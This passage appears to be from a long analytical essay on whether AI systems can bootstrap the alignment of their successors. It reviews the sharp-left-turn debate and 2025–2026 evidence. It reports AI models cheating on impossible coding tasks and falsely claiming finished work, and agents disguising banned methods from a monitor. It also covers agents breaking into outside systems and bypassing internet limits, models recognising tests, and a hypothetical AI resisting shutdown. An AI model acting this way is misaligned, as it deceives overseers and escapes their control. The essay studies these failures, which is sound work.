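The objection would be much weaker if people without expertise, working with AI help, caught planted errors about as often as experts do, and if agents gave calibrated forecasts for events that depend on one another. It would be stronger if planted errors kept getting through while the reviewers became more confident. Both tests, however, would cover only questions that somebody had managed to answer. Griffin thinks the disagreement is partly about how much research on today's models reveals about superhuman ones, and how smoothly models change from one to the next. If Agent N+1 works much as Agent N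 did, a review process that caught Agent N's errors will probably catch its successor's too. After an abrupt change, the process would be well tested only for errors that the new agent no longer makes.

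## The objection that abilities jump ahead of alignment (the sharp left turn)

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted an abrupt change of this kind, which he called the sharp left turn. He expects some team to build an AI that can apply what it has learned far outside the situations it trained on. It would master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. It would probably need no training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without being bred for rocket engineering. At the same time, the alignment its developers had instilled would prove shallow and fail.

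Soares had in mind an AI gaining the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He argued that the AI need not redesign itself to do this, since people can't redesign their own brains yet outperform every other animal at a huge range of tasks. He is pessimistic mainly because he thinks hardly anyone is working on how to keep a system aligned through the turn, or how to align it afterwards. He doesn't think alignment is unusually hard as a scientific problem. He also doesn't ask for proof of safety, and would call a system safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

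### Why abilities would generalise and alignment would not

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind, which trains its AI in many games and simulations to pursue goals that the operators describe in English. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, which should make it accept being shut down, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, which should limit the damage it does. OpenMind also trains it out of a habit of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. The AI answers moral questions as well as any others, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then its abilities begin to generalise. It still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere. But it can achieve little once it is switched off, so it starts to resist shutdown, and deceives people when that helps.

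Soares and Yudkowsky explain the difference by saying that abilities have a common core. Good reasoning works in much the same way in every subject, just as the same arithmetic applies to apples and to money, so many different kinds of training push a system towards it. Soares compares this to sliding into a well. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail. Yudkowsky's phrase for this, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), is "reality hits back". Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. An AI whose goal differs slightly from the one its developers intended can have accurate beliefs and still score perfectly in training, as long as both goals lead to the same actions there. A system can therefore acquire the common core of abilities with almost any goal.

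The objection's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured animals with higher inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those that passed on more of their genes, directly or through relatives. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about fitness. Humans eventually could, but they didn't adopt fitness as their goal. They kept eating for pleasure and invented condoms. Soares noted that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their pleasure in a good meal with calculations about reproduction.

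He also used evolution to answer people who expect gradual progress. For a very long time, animals set the records for speed in the air, altitude and carrying capacity. Then one species began to build machines, and all three records started rising much faster.

### The premise under attack

Soares objects to the second premise of the induction, the step. A method's success on Agent N is evidence about Agent N+1 only if the two are similar in the ways that matter, and Soares thinks that at some point they won't be. Nine successful rounds would then be weak evidence about the tenth, since no method would have been tested on a system like the new one. In the earlier model of drift, this round would push r above 1, because the new agent would have both the ability and a reason to protect its error from correction.

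MIRI's *The Problem* makes the related claim that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. In board games and in predicting protein shapes, AI systems spent little or no time at the level of the best human professionals before far surpassing it. If general intelligence follows the same pattern, few or no generations of AI helpers will be about as good as people. One reader of *The Problem* objected that its overall outlook effectively relies on very fast progress.

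Yudkowsky and Soares write that their concerns "do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow" (*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Their best guess is that machine intelligence has thresholds, but they put more weight on the difference between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough that a mistake can't be undone. Even if abilities rise smoothly, some generation has to cross that line.

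This could happen even if an AI's basic skill rises gradually. Suppose, as an invented example, that getting past a developer's safeguards takes twenty actions in a row, and one failure ruins the attempt. An AI that succeeds at each action 80% of the time gets through all twenty about 1% of the time. At 90% it gets through 12% of the time, and at 99% it gets through 82% of the time. The last AI can usually get past the safeguards, which earlier ones could rarely do, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about how it will behave. But a developer who had measured the success rate over all twenty actions would have seen the 1% and the 12% first. Gradual progress therefore gives a warning, but people have to look for it and be willing to stop.

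### Page 190

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI help with alignment would arrive too late. On page 190 of their book, they write that the AI needed to align a superintelligence "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". In their view, an honest AI of human ability would admit that it couldn't solve the problem either. Developers would need one more capable than humanity's geniuses, and they couldn't trust it until they had solved alignment. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* quotes the book's online resources, which add that a direct solution tends to require understanding intelligence well enough to craft it, and that scientists have made only a little progress on this in seventy years.

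If this is right, the first useful Agent N will already have gone through the sharp left turn, so the chain can't start. Carlsmith instead expects a suitable helper to arrive before any AI that could escape human control.

Clymer answered the book in September 2025 in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. He doubts that the helper has to surpass humanity's geniuses. Developers would need agents they can trust with machine-learning research that takes a person a year. They would then ask those agents to build one that can be trusted with two-year tasks. This works only if building the two-year agent is a one-year task. Clymer suggests that many one-year agents could grade a single two-year agent. They could also train it on hard forecasting questions from the past, whose answers they know but it doesn't.

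Running many copies of AI researchers would help as well. Clymer imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each working at ten times human speed. In three months they would do 25,000 years of work. But each copy would have had only two and a half years to think, and Clymer accepts that this might matter if the problem needs a long series of ideas that each depend on the one before.

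Clymer agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people can't predict what an AI will do once it has far more power than it had in training. For example, an AI in charge of a country's armed forces could replace people with puppets that praise it, which was never an option in training. But he thinks a research agent would be doing tasks much like the ones it trained on. It might be able to seize power, but only by disobeying its instructions. He sees no reason to be confident that it would disobey, although he allows that the first capable agents might be schemers.

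Two readers who replied to Clymer identified what this depends on. One argued that a year of valuable research requires general reasoning, and that an agent capable of it could also ask why it is doing the work and what would happen if it took over. Those thoughts would be new even if the task were familiar. The other doubted that the rounds resemble one another, because a method that stops a model from making up facts does little to stop it from flattering people. The same reader compared the chain to computer security, where engineers constantly repair flaws but new features keep creating more, so the number never falls to zero.

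Clymer is more convincing than the book about the first AI helper. The book assumes that no team of human-level researchers, however large or fast, could solve alignment, and a small field's slow progress is weak evidence for that. Clymer is less convincing about later rounds, because he assumes that aligning a more powerful system is the same task, only slightly harder.

### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

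In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argued that the comparison with evolution should carry no weight. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. In Pope's account, humans pulled ahead because they could teach their children, which preserved some of this learning. Pope assumed that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. On these assumptions, even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

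Pope thinks AI companies have no such reserve. They use most of their computing power to train one large model and relatively little to search for better designs, and each new model uses several times as much computation as the last. He also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another. A modern person's brain learns from birth in the modern world, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs of the same design.

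Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that a case can still be evidence after it has been fully explained, and that few historical comparisons would count as evidence otherwise. This is fair, but Pope's explanation weakens the general claim that abilities tend to jump, because the cause he identifies is mostly absent from AI training. Pope accepts that AI doing AI research could still produce fast progress, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance.

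Critics also question how badly evolution failed. Clymer points out that most people still want children, and usually want their own rather than those of a genetically superior donor. Other writers add that humans have not died out and may yet spread through the universe.

Byrnes, who approaches alignment through neuroscience, agrees that evolution is a poor model for AI training. Byrnes instead imagines a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Unlike evolution, Ev chooses her creatures' drives deliberately, as AI developers do. She gives them hunger, a liking for sugar and an aversion to pain, and tests them in the Africa of the time, where they behave much as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone until 2025, when she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress hunger. She may or may not be pleased, but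 she would certainly be surprised. People invented options that she had never tested, and this part of Soares's argument survives Pope's criticism.

### The claim that alignment generalises further

Pope and Beren Millidge, another critic of Soares, argue that alignment may generalise further than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will already cover many things that neither people nor the AI can yet do.

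Language models also have an advantage over apes. No ape had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made apes care about it directly. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, and Clymer notes that it already has the concept of following instructions before anyone rewards it for doing so. Models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of English tasks have also followed instructions about programming and in other languages.

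Pope also looked at the record of AI development. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in ability, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any of the 88 pairs. For example, developers who devised training from human feedback for older models could expect it to work on models trained with a better balance of size and data. This supports the step from one generation to the next across the ordinary improvements of that period. Soares could reply that none of the eleven advances was the kind of change he means.

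Soares also expected AIs to get better at moral questions as they got better at everything else, and said this would show little about what they would want after the turn. A model can know what people want without wanting it, but its understanding still matters, because its developers then only have to make it care about something it can already represent.

### Byrnes on supervised and independent AI

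Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. He describes discovery as a loop in which someone produces ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month, with only pens and paper, would come out knowing more mathematics. They don't need an outside score, because they can sense which ideas hold together. In early 2025, Byrnes judged that public AI models couldn't run this loop to any significant degree without people, who did much of the selecting and building.

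As long as people stay in the loop, they can say what they want each time a discovery creates a new option, and the optimists are roughly right. Replying to a reader, Byrnes conceded that problems like the sharp left turn would definitely disappear if every AI always had basically the same concepts, powers and ways of thinking as its supervisors, and the supervisors continuously realigned it. He called that assumption dubious, but the bootstrapping argument needs roughly the same one. A chain with small enough steps might keep each supervisor similar to the system it supervises, so the dispute is about whether anyone can build such a chain.

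Byrnes doubts it for a reason similar to the one on page 190. He accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers 50% more productive, but thinks that making them ten times as productive, or replacing them, would require AI that can run the whole research loop. He calls it a "chicken-and-egg error" to count on that AI to solve the problems it creates. He would bet on a transition longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but cynically expects people to waste the time.

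He also expects a new kind of AI to run the loop. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that language models get most of their competence by imitating human text, so they also pick up a good deal of human decency. The new AI would learn mainly from rewards, as he thinks brains do, and would keep learning as it worked. It would know that other people are kind without being inclined to be kind itself. Developers would have to write a reward that made it care about people, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how.

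He gives three reasons why using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones would fail here. First, nobody would have a trustworthy AI to begin with, because language models are trustworthy enough but not capable enough, and even a weak AI of the new kind would be untrustworthy. Second, the supervisor would have to learn the new ideas and options that might have changed the stronger system's aims, and its own aims could change in the same way. Third, spot checks would not work. If a system has spent six months building a company, each decision depends on everything it has learned, so a supervisor judging one decision must repeat much of the work.

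The second reason is the most serious problem for the bootstrapping argument, which assumes that a supervisor can get close enough to a more capable system to understand it and still keep its own values. Byrnes suggests that a supervisor can't do both.

Greenblatt replied under Byrnes's post that even if a new kind of AI replaces language models, developers will have a weak version of it before a strong one, and could probably combine it with language models. He expects many methods of training, inspecting and controlling AI to carry over. Byrnes doesn't think staying with language models avoids the danger either. If they become generally intelligent, he expects that to come from much more learning from rewards and less imitation, which would remove the main reason they are decent now.

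### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 shows

AI improved very quickly in these two years, but each new model resembled the one before it. No developer has reported a model whose abilities leapt ahead in every field while all its alignment training failed. Some developers realigned their models between rounds, as the gradual view predicts. The cheating that alarmed Leike in models trained heavily with rewards fits Byrnes's account, but Anthropic's later models did much better on the company's audits.

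All of this is compatible with Soares's view, because he expected better scores before the turn and warned that they would create a false sense of security. It still counts somewhat against his view, though a run of good rounds can make the whole theory less likely and the next round more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives an 80% chance to a turn at one of ten levels of ability, each equally likely, and a 20% chance to no turn at all. If five levels pass without a turn, the overall chance of one falls from 80% to 67%, but the chance that it comes at the next level rises from 8% to 13%.

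Evidence from these years can't show how an AI behaves when it could really take over, or how Byrnes's new kind of AI would behave. It is a little more informative about whether today's agents can run his loop. Agents have done very well on research problems where people supplied a score, but when they wrote papers on two open-ended questions without a score, experts rejected the papers. Byrnes would expect roughly this of systems that rely on outside checks, though two questions are a small sample.

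Soares said he might change his mind if people gained a real technical understanding of intelligence, or if AIs passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He couldn't specify the levels but hoped he would recognise them. This is a weakness in the theory, because critics can't tell in advance which successes would count. He also admitted that most of the early evidence he expected had already arrived, and that people who were sceptical then would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, which he found inconvenient.

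Byrnes's view is easier to test. If AI made alignment research ten times faster while people still chose the ideas and judged the results, his chicken-and-egg objection would be wrong. In August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its own research less than twice as fast, so the test remains open. People who expect gradual progress would have reason to worry if several unrelated alignment methods failed at once after a modest gain in ability. Developers could look for this by applying one model's alignment training, unchanged, to models several generations later and recording whether its effect weakens steadily or collapses.

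An early, weak AI that keeps learning for months would test both views more directly. If Greenblatt is right, developers will have such an AI before they have a dangerous one, and can check whether it still accepts correction after its ideas have changed. If it doesn't, that would support Byrnes's case while people could still respond. If it does, that would weaken his case considerably, though Yudkowsky and Soares would point out that the AI was too weak to gain anything by resisting.

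## Is any current AI good enough to start the chain?

The AI that Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about doesn't exist yet. But companies already use AI systems for a large part of their research, and one of these would be the obvious choice for Agent 0. Most of the evidence on whether any of them is good enough dates from 2026, and most of it comes from the companies that built them.

### What the first system needs

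Agent 0 must not be scheming, must make an honest effort on work that nobody can check, and must be a good enough researcher to help align its successor. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a model with no hidden aim may still have learned to make unfinished work look finished, because the people grading it in training couldn't tell the difference. Its research on Agent 1 could then be as misleading as a schemer's.

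How good Agent 0 has to be depends on how long people stay involved. If they step out at the start, Conitzer warns, Agent 0 is the last system they align, and the alignment of every later system depends on it. He doubts they would align it well, because they don't agree on what they are preparing for. His October working group tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. Its suggestions ranged from fixing software security holes to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes, and he concluded that its members had been imagining different futures.

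Conitzer allows one possible exception, an AI that could simulate humans faithfully and so keep consulting them. A less faithful simulation would rely on the AI's own model of people, which is part of what needs aligning.

In most versions of bootstrapping, people check several rounds before they leave, so they could still catch a flaw in Agent 0. But people can stop checking without deciding to. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a setting they know well, people will find it hard to push back against a superhuman AI. A developer who accepts a weak Agent 0 and relies on later checks to make up for it is therefore taking a considerable risk.

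The standard would be impossibly high if Agent 0 had to want exactly what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training produces a tangle of strange, inhuman drives, which would lead to disaster in a powerful enough AI. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that the drives may well be strange, and that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would leave a world with almost nothing of value to people. But he thinks developers should try not to give AIs long-term goals of their own. An AI like Agent 0 would need to follow instructions and turn down opportunities to act against them, but its reasons needn't resemble a person's. Image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no human would.

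This makes the base case easier to meet, but Carlsmith admits it leaves several problems. An AI with some long-term aims might follow every rule it has absorbed and still find a harmful plan that none of them covers. It is also harder to predict how an AI with strange motives will act in new situations. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people. He wants the first generations to help people get out of that position quickly. If he is right about what matters, the most useful thing to know about a candidate is how it behaves when it could exceed its authority.

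### The evidence from audits and risk ratings

Leike's optimism in *Alignment is not solved* rested mainly on the audit scores of Anthropic's models, but he noted that OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved, and he rated GPT-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.5. The models may have scored better merely because they had learned to recognise the audits. To estimate how much this mattered, Anthropic examined Opus 4.5 internally and found that some of its training data was making it much more aware of being tested. After the team removed that data, the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concluded that test awareness explained little of the improvement, though he couldn't say whether this was true of other companies' models.

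Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He argues that models learn much about human values from human writing, and that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, says the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has had to do yet. That is a reason to worry about later generations, but a current model could still be fit to start the chain.

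Anthropic still rates its own models favourably, but slightly less so than before. In July it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the automated audit. When it monitored internal use of the model, it caught attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and these were made to finish the user's task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating three weeks later, and the company kept it again for Mythos 5.2 in November.

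The August analysis behind these ratings relies heavily on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. It gives four reasons: the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarially designed training, the specific way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Taken alone, none of these supports more than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion holds if the reasons are fairly independent, but they may not be. If models behaved well only when they recognised a test, both the current results and much of the experience with earlier models could be misleading. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, so an AI already has a small part in evaluating the alignment of models like itself.

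### What automated researchers did with ten known faults

Anthropic's August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is the best evidence that current systems can do useful alignment research. The researchers chose ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, invented claims, leaking private information and exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring. For each fault, four agents surveyed the published literature, then five others, built on Claude Opus 4.8, searched for a fix in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent described its proposed method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an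 hour, received a score and tried again. All five agents could see one another's results.

The scoring made it hard to succeed with narrow tricks. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. The agents still reduced all ten faults and, according to Anthropic's summary, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For every fault, the top method also did better than no treatment on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods nearly always helped in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

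The 28 human researchers offered 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. For three of those faults, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general ability. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the average human idea. The agents' lead over the best human idea was smaller, at 20%. The comparison also favours the agents because each of their winning methods had the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the humans had one try. Anthropic's researchers therefore suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

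A smaller experiment in the same study came closer to one round of the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

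This is encouraging, but the capability gap was very small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. The 65% also comes from the audit whose results Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it is weaker evidence than the unseen benchmark in the main experiment. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains in either experiment would survive long further training on other tasks, which a real successor would go through.

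The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they only resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. But in ten they built training data that imitated a benchmark while trying to evade the monitor, and in eight they tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer (some attempts involved more than one of these). None of these methods became a reported result. The share is small, but these agents were doing alignment research, and Agent 0 must not mislead its reviewer. The researchers think their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so nobody knows how well the monitor would work against an agent that did.

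This study used benchmarks for much of the judging, and current models seem weakest as researchers when they have to use judgement. Anthropic wrote in September that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research staff. In November it tested Mythos 5.2 in an exercise on biological research and found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes this finding and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low. But he objects to Anthropic's view that its models have not yet sped up its research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had just estimated the speedup at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three times.

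### Cheating and false reports

Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time without any warning, and 12.5% of the time when the testers told it not to cheat. Earlier Claude models responded less to the same warning, as the figures for two of them in *Reward Hacking* show. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, used a different impossible task and counted how often the model falsely claimed to have finished it.

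| Test | Model | How often it misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45%, or 37.5% when told not to |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5%, or 20% when told not to |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45%, or 12.5% when told not to |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | GPT-5.4 | 7% |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | GPT-5.5 | 29% |

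These rates don't fall steadily from one model to the next. The model's response to the warning is good news for Anthropic, since a model that stops when told to is easier to correct. But it also suggests that the model can avoid cheating and often doesn't unless warned. On unfamiliar research, nobody will know which warnings to give.

Impossible tasks exaggerate the problem, because most real tasks have an honest solution. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 had. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the rate for the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as about one in 400 real coding tasks by OpenAI's staff. This rate counts actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, including making up research results. It might be tolerable in a coding assistant, but if a developer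 ran a million research tasks on Agent 1 at the same rate, about 2,500 would contain such an action, and nobody would know which ones.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that it produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and was much less likely to claim it had completed work that it hadn't. Its successors in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. However, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes, citing OpenAI's own account, that they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is a serious fault in a system whose reports people will rely on to judge the next one.

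Greenblatt complained of the same habit in Redwood Research's April 2026 post. He believes the models he used were trying to appear successful. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had carried out all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, so it had the information but hadn't volunteered it. He found that models seemed to barely try on the work that is hardest to check, such as conceptual writing. He said he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest.

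He doesn't think these models are scheming. He blames training that rewarded work for looking complete when graders couldn't check it properly. But he describes how the same training could lead to scheming. Companies prefer training methods that produce models that behave well in actual use. That filter would let through models that exploit their training and then behave well afterwards, including schemers.

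This is one researcher's experience with models that companies have since replaced. He also found them much worse than he expected from Anthropic's system cards. He thinks this was partly because the company had fitted its models to its own measures. Any developer who certifies Agent 0 with in-house tests could make the same mistake.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The agents plainly exceeded their authority when they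 had the chance, but this isn't clear evidence of scheming, because no agent needed a lasting hidden aim to take part.

More than half of them joined in, which is also a bad sign for plans in which many similar agents watch over one another. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of agents, which a chain would rely on, produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

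*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the open internet. If Claude believed them, it could have thought it was only doing its job. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about motives than the Hugging Face attack, but they are good evidence that misbehaviour is hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, which dated from January and came to light only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

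In September an agent that OpenAI was training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). These incidents contributed to several pauses in training. In November Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run until January 2027, partly to raise its alignment standards first (HuffPost Greece, *Anthropic*).

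The shelving complicates the case for both optimists and pessimists. OpenAI found the fault before release and stopped, as the bootstrapping plan requires. But the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had a perfect score on a test for the same kind of fault. OpenAI had built the test after the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, which GPT-5.6 Sol did 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. Either Astra's improvement didn't carry over to the next version, or it was less complete than the score suggested.

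GPT-6 Astra looked far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test, but a British government test suggests that the improvement was less complete. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Sol did so in 6.3%.

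### When models know they are being tested

Astra may have done well on some tests because it recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples when Astra was reasoning at length, Forkast reported. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test awareness.

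A clean test record is weaker evidence that a model isn't scheming if the model recognises more of the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scheming model misbehaves in one in ten of the tests it mistakes for real use, and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 41 tests out of 100, it has about a 0.2% chance of behaving well in all 100, so a clean record would be strong evidence. If it recognises 95, the chance is 59%, and a clean record would be very weak evidence. The true share of recognised tests may be higher than 41.1%, because that figure counts only samples with visible signs of awareness, and a model may recognise a test without showing it. Dramatic tests, in which the model gets a chance to do serious harm, are probably the easiest to recognise.

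Leike's finding that test awareness played a minor part concerned Opus 4.5, whose awareness came largely from one removable set of data. Removing data may not help with a model that notices tests because it is generally observant. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable, since GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitoring a model's actions still works to some extent, and Forkast notes that Astra was easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol by this method alone.

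Watching models in real use avoids part of the problem because there is no test to recognise, but ordinary coding tasks rarely offer anything that a schemer would risk exposure for. Developers therefore have only artificial evidence about high-stakes behaviour, where the base case needs realistic evidence. An agent used to being tested may also treat a real system as part of an exercise, and Anthropic's four incidents show how much damage it could excuse that way.

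### Evidence that would establish the base case

Current models are good enough to work on faults that people can already measure, while people choose the measures and check the results. No developer has shown that a model is good enough to start the chain. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that current alignment isn't good enough for AIs to take over alignment research, partly because developers still haven't solved dishonesty and reward gaming, and partly because they also need to align systems made up of vast numbers of agents. Evidence from later in 2026 mostly supports that view. There is reasonably good evidence that today's models don't deliberately scheme, though tests are becoming less able to show this. The case for current models is weakest on whether they make an honest effort at work that nobody can check.

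A developer could strengthen the evidence on scheming by training some models to have hidden aims and asking auditors, who don't know which models these are, to find them. If the auditors caught nearly all of these models, including any that suspected a test, then finding no hidden aims in Agent 0 would be much stronger evidence that it has none, especially if the auditors didn't work for the developer.

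To test for honest effort, researchers could extend the known-answer tests that Bowkis and colleagues propose by comparing each agent's report of a project's flaws with an expert's list. Agents would have to omit few problems on hard-to-check projects, and continue to do so through further training and several new versions. GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason to insist on the last condition. Greenblatt estimates a roughly 45% chance that the behaviour he described will have virtually disappeared on tasks like his by April 2027. If it does, researchers should check whether it has also disappeared on work that experts disagree about.

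Anthropic's August study proposes training a model to predict a generation's faults from what developers knew about the previous one. The researchers have several generations of past models to practise on. Conitzer isn't sure that anyone clearly foresaw the safety failures of the past two years. A developer who can't predict how the next model will fail has little basis for saying the current one is ready to align it.

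## How much more capable can the next generation be?

The capability gap between Agent N and Agent N+1 needs a limit, because the more a new model differs from the one before it, the harder it is to predict how it will fail. Bowkis and colleagues expect the research needed to align a successor to get harder as agents improve. More capable agents produce more complicated work, such as more elaborate experiments, and have more ways to misbehave, so overseers have more to test for.

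A developer who wants to limit the capability gap between generations needs a way to measure it. Chess ratings measure such a gap by turning wins and losses between two players into a difference in points. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. These measures can show that one system is more capable than another, but developers need an experiment to find out whether the weaker one can supervise the stronger.

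### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the experiment that most later work builds on. People can't yet practise on a system more capable than themselves, so the OpenAI team used a weak model in place of people. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do without the labelling errors.

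They called their measure of success "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right. The large model gets 90% right after learning from correct answers, but 75% as a student learning from the teacher's answers. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of 0.

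A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably has some ability to judge whether the code does what the user asked, so the teacher's labels may only need to specify that task.

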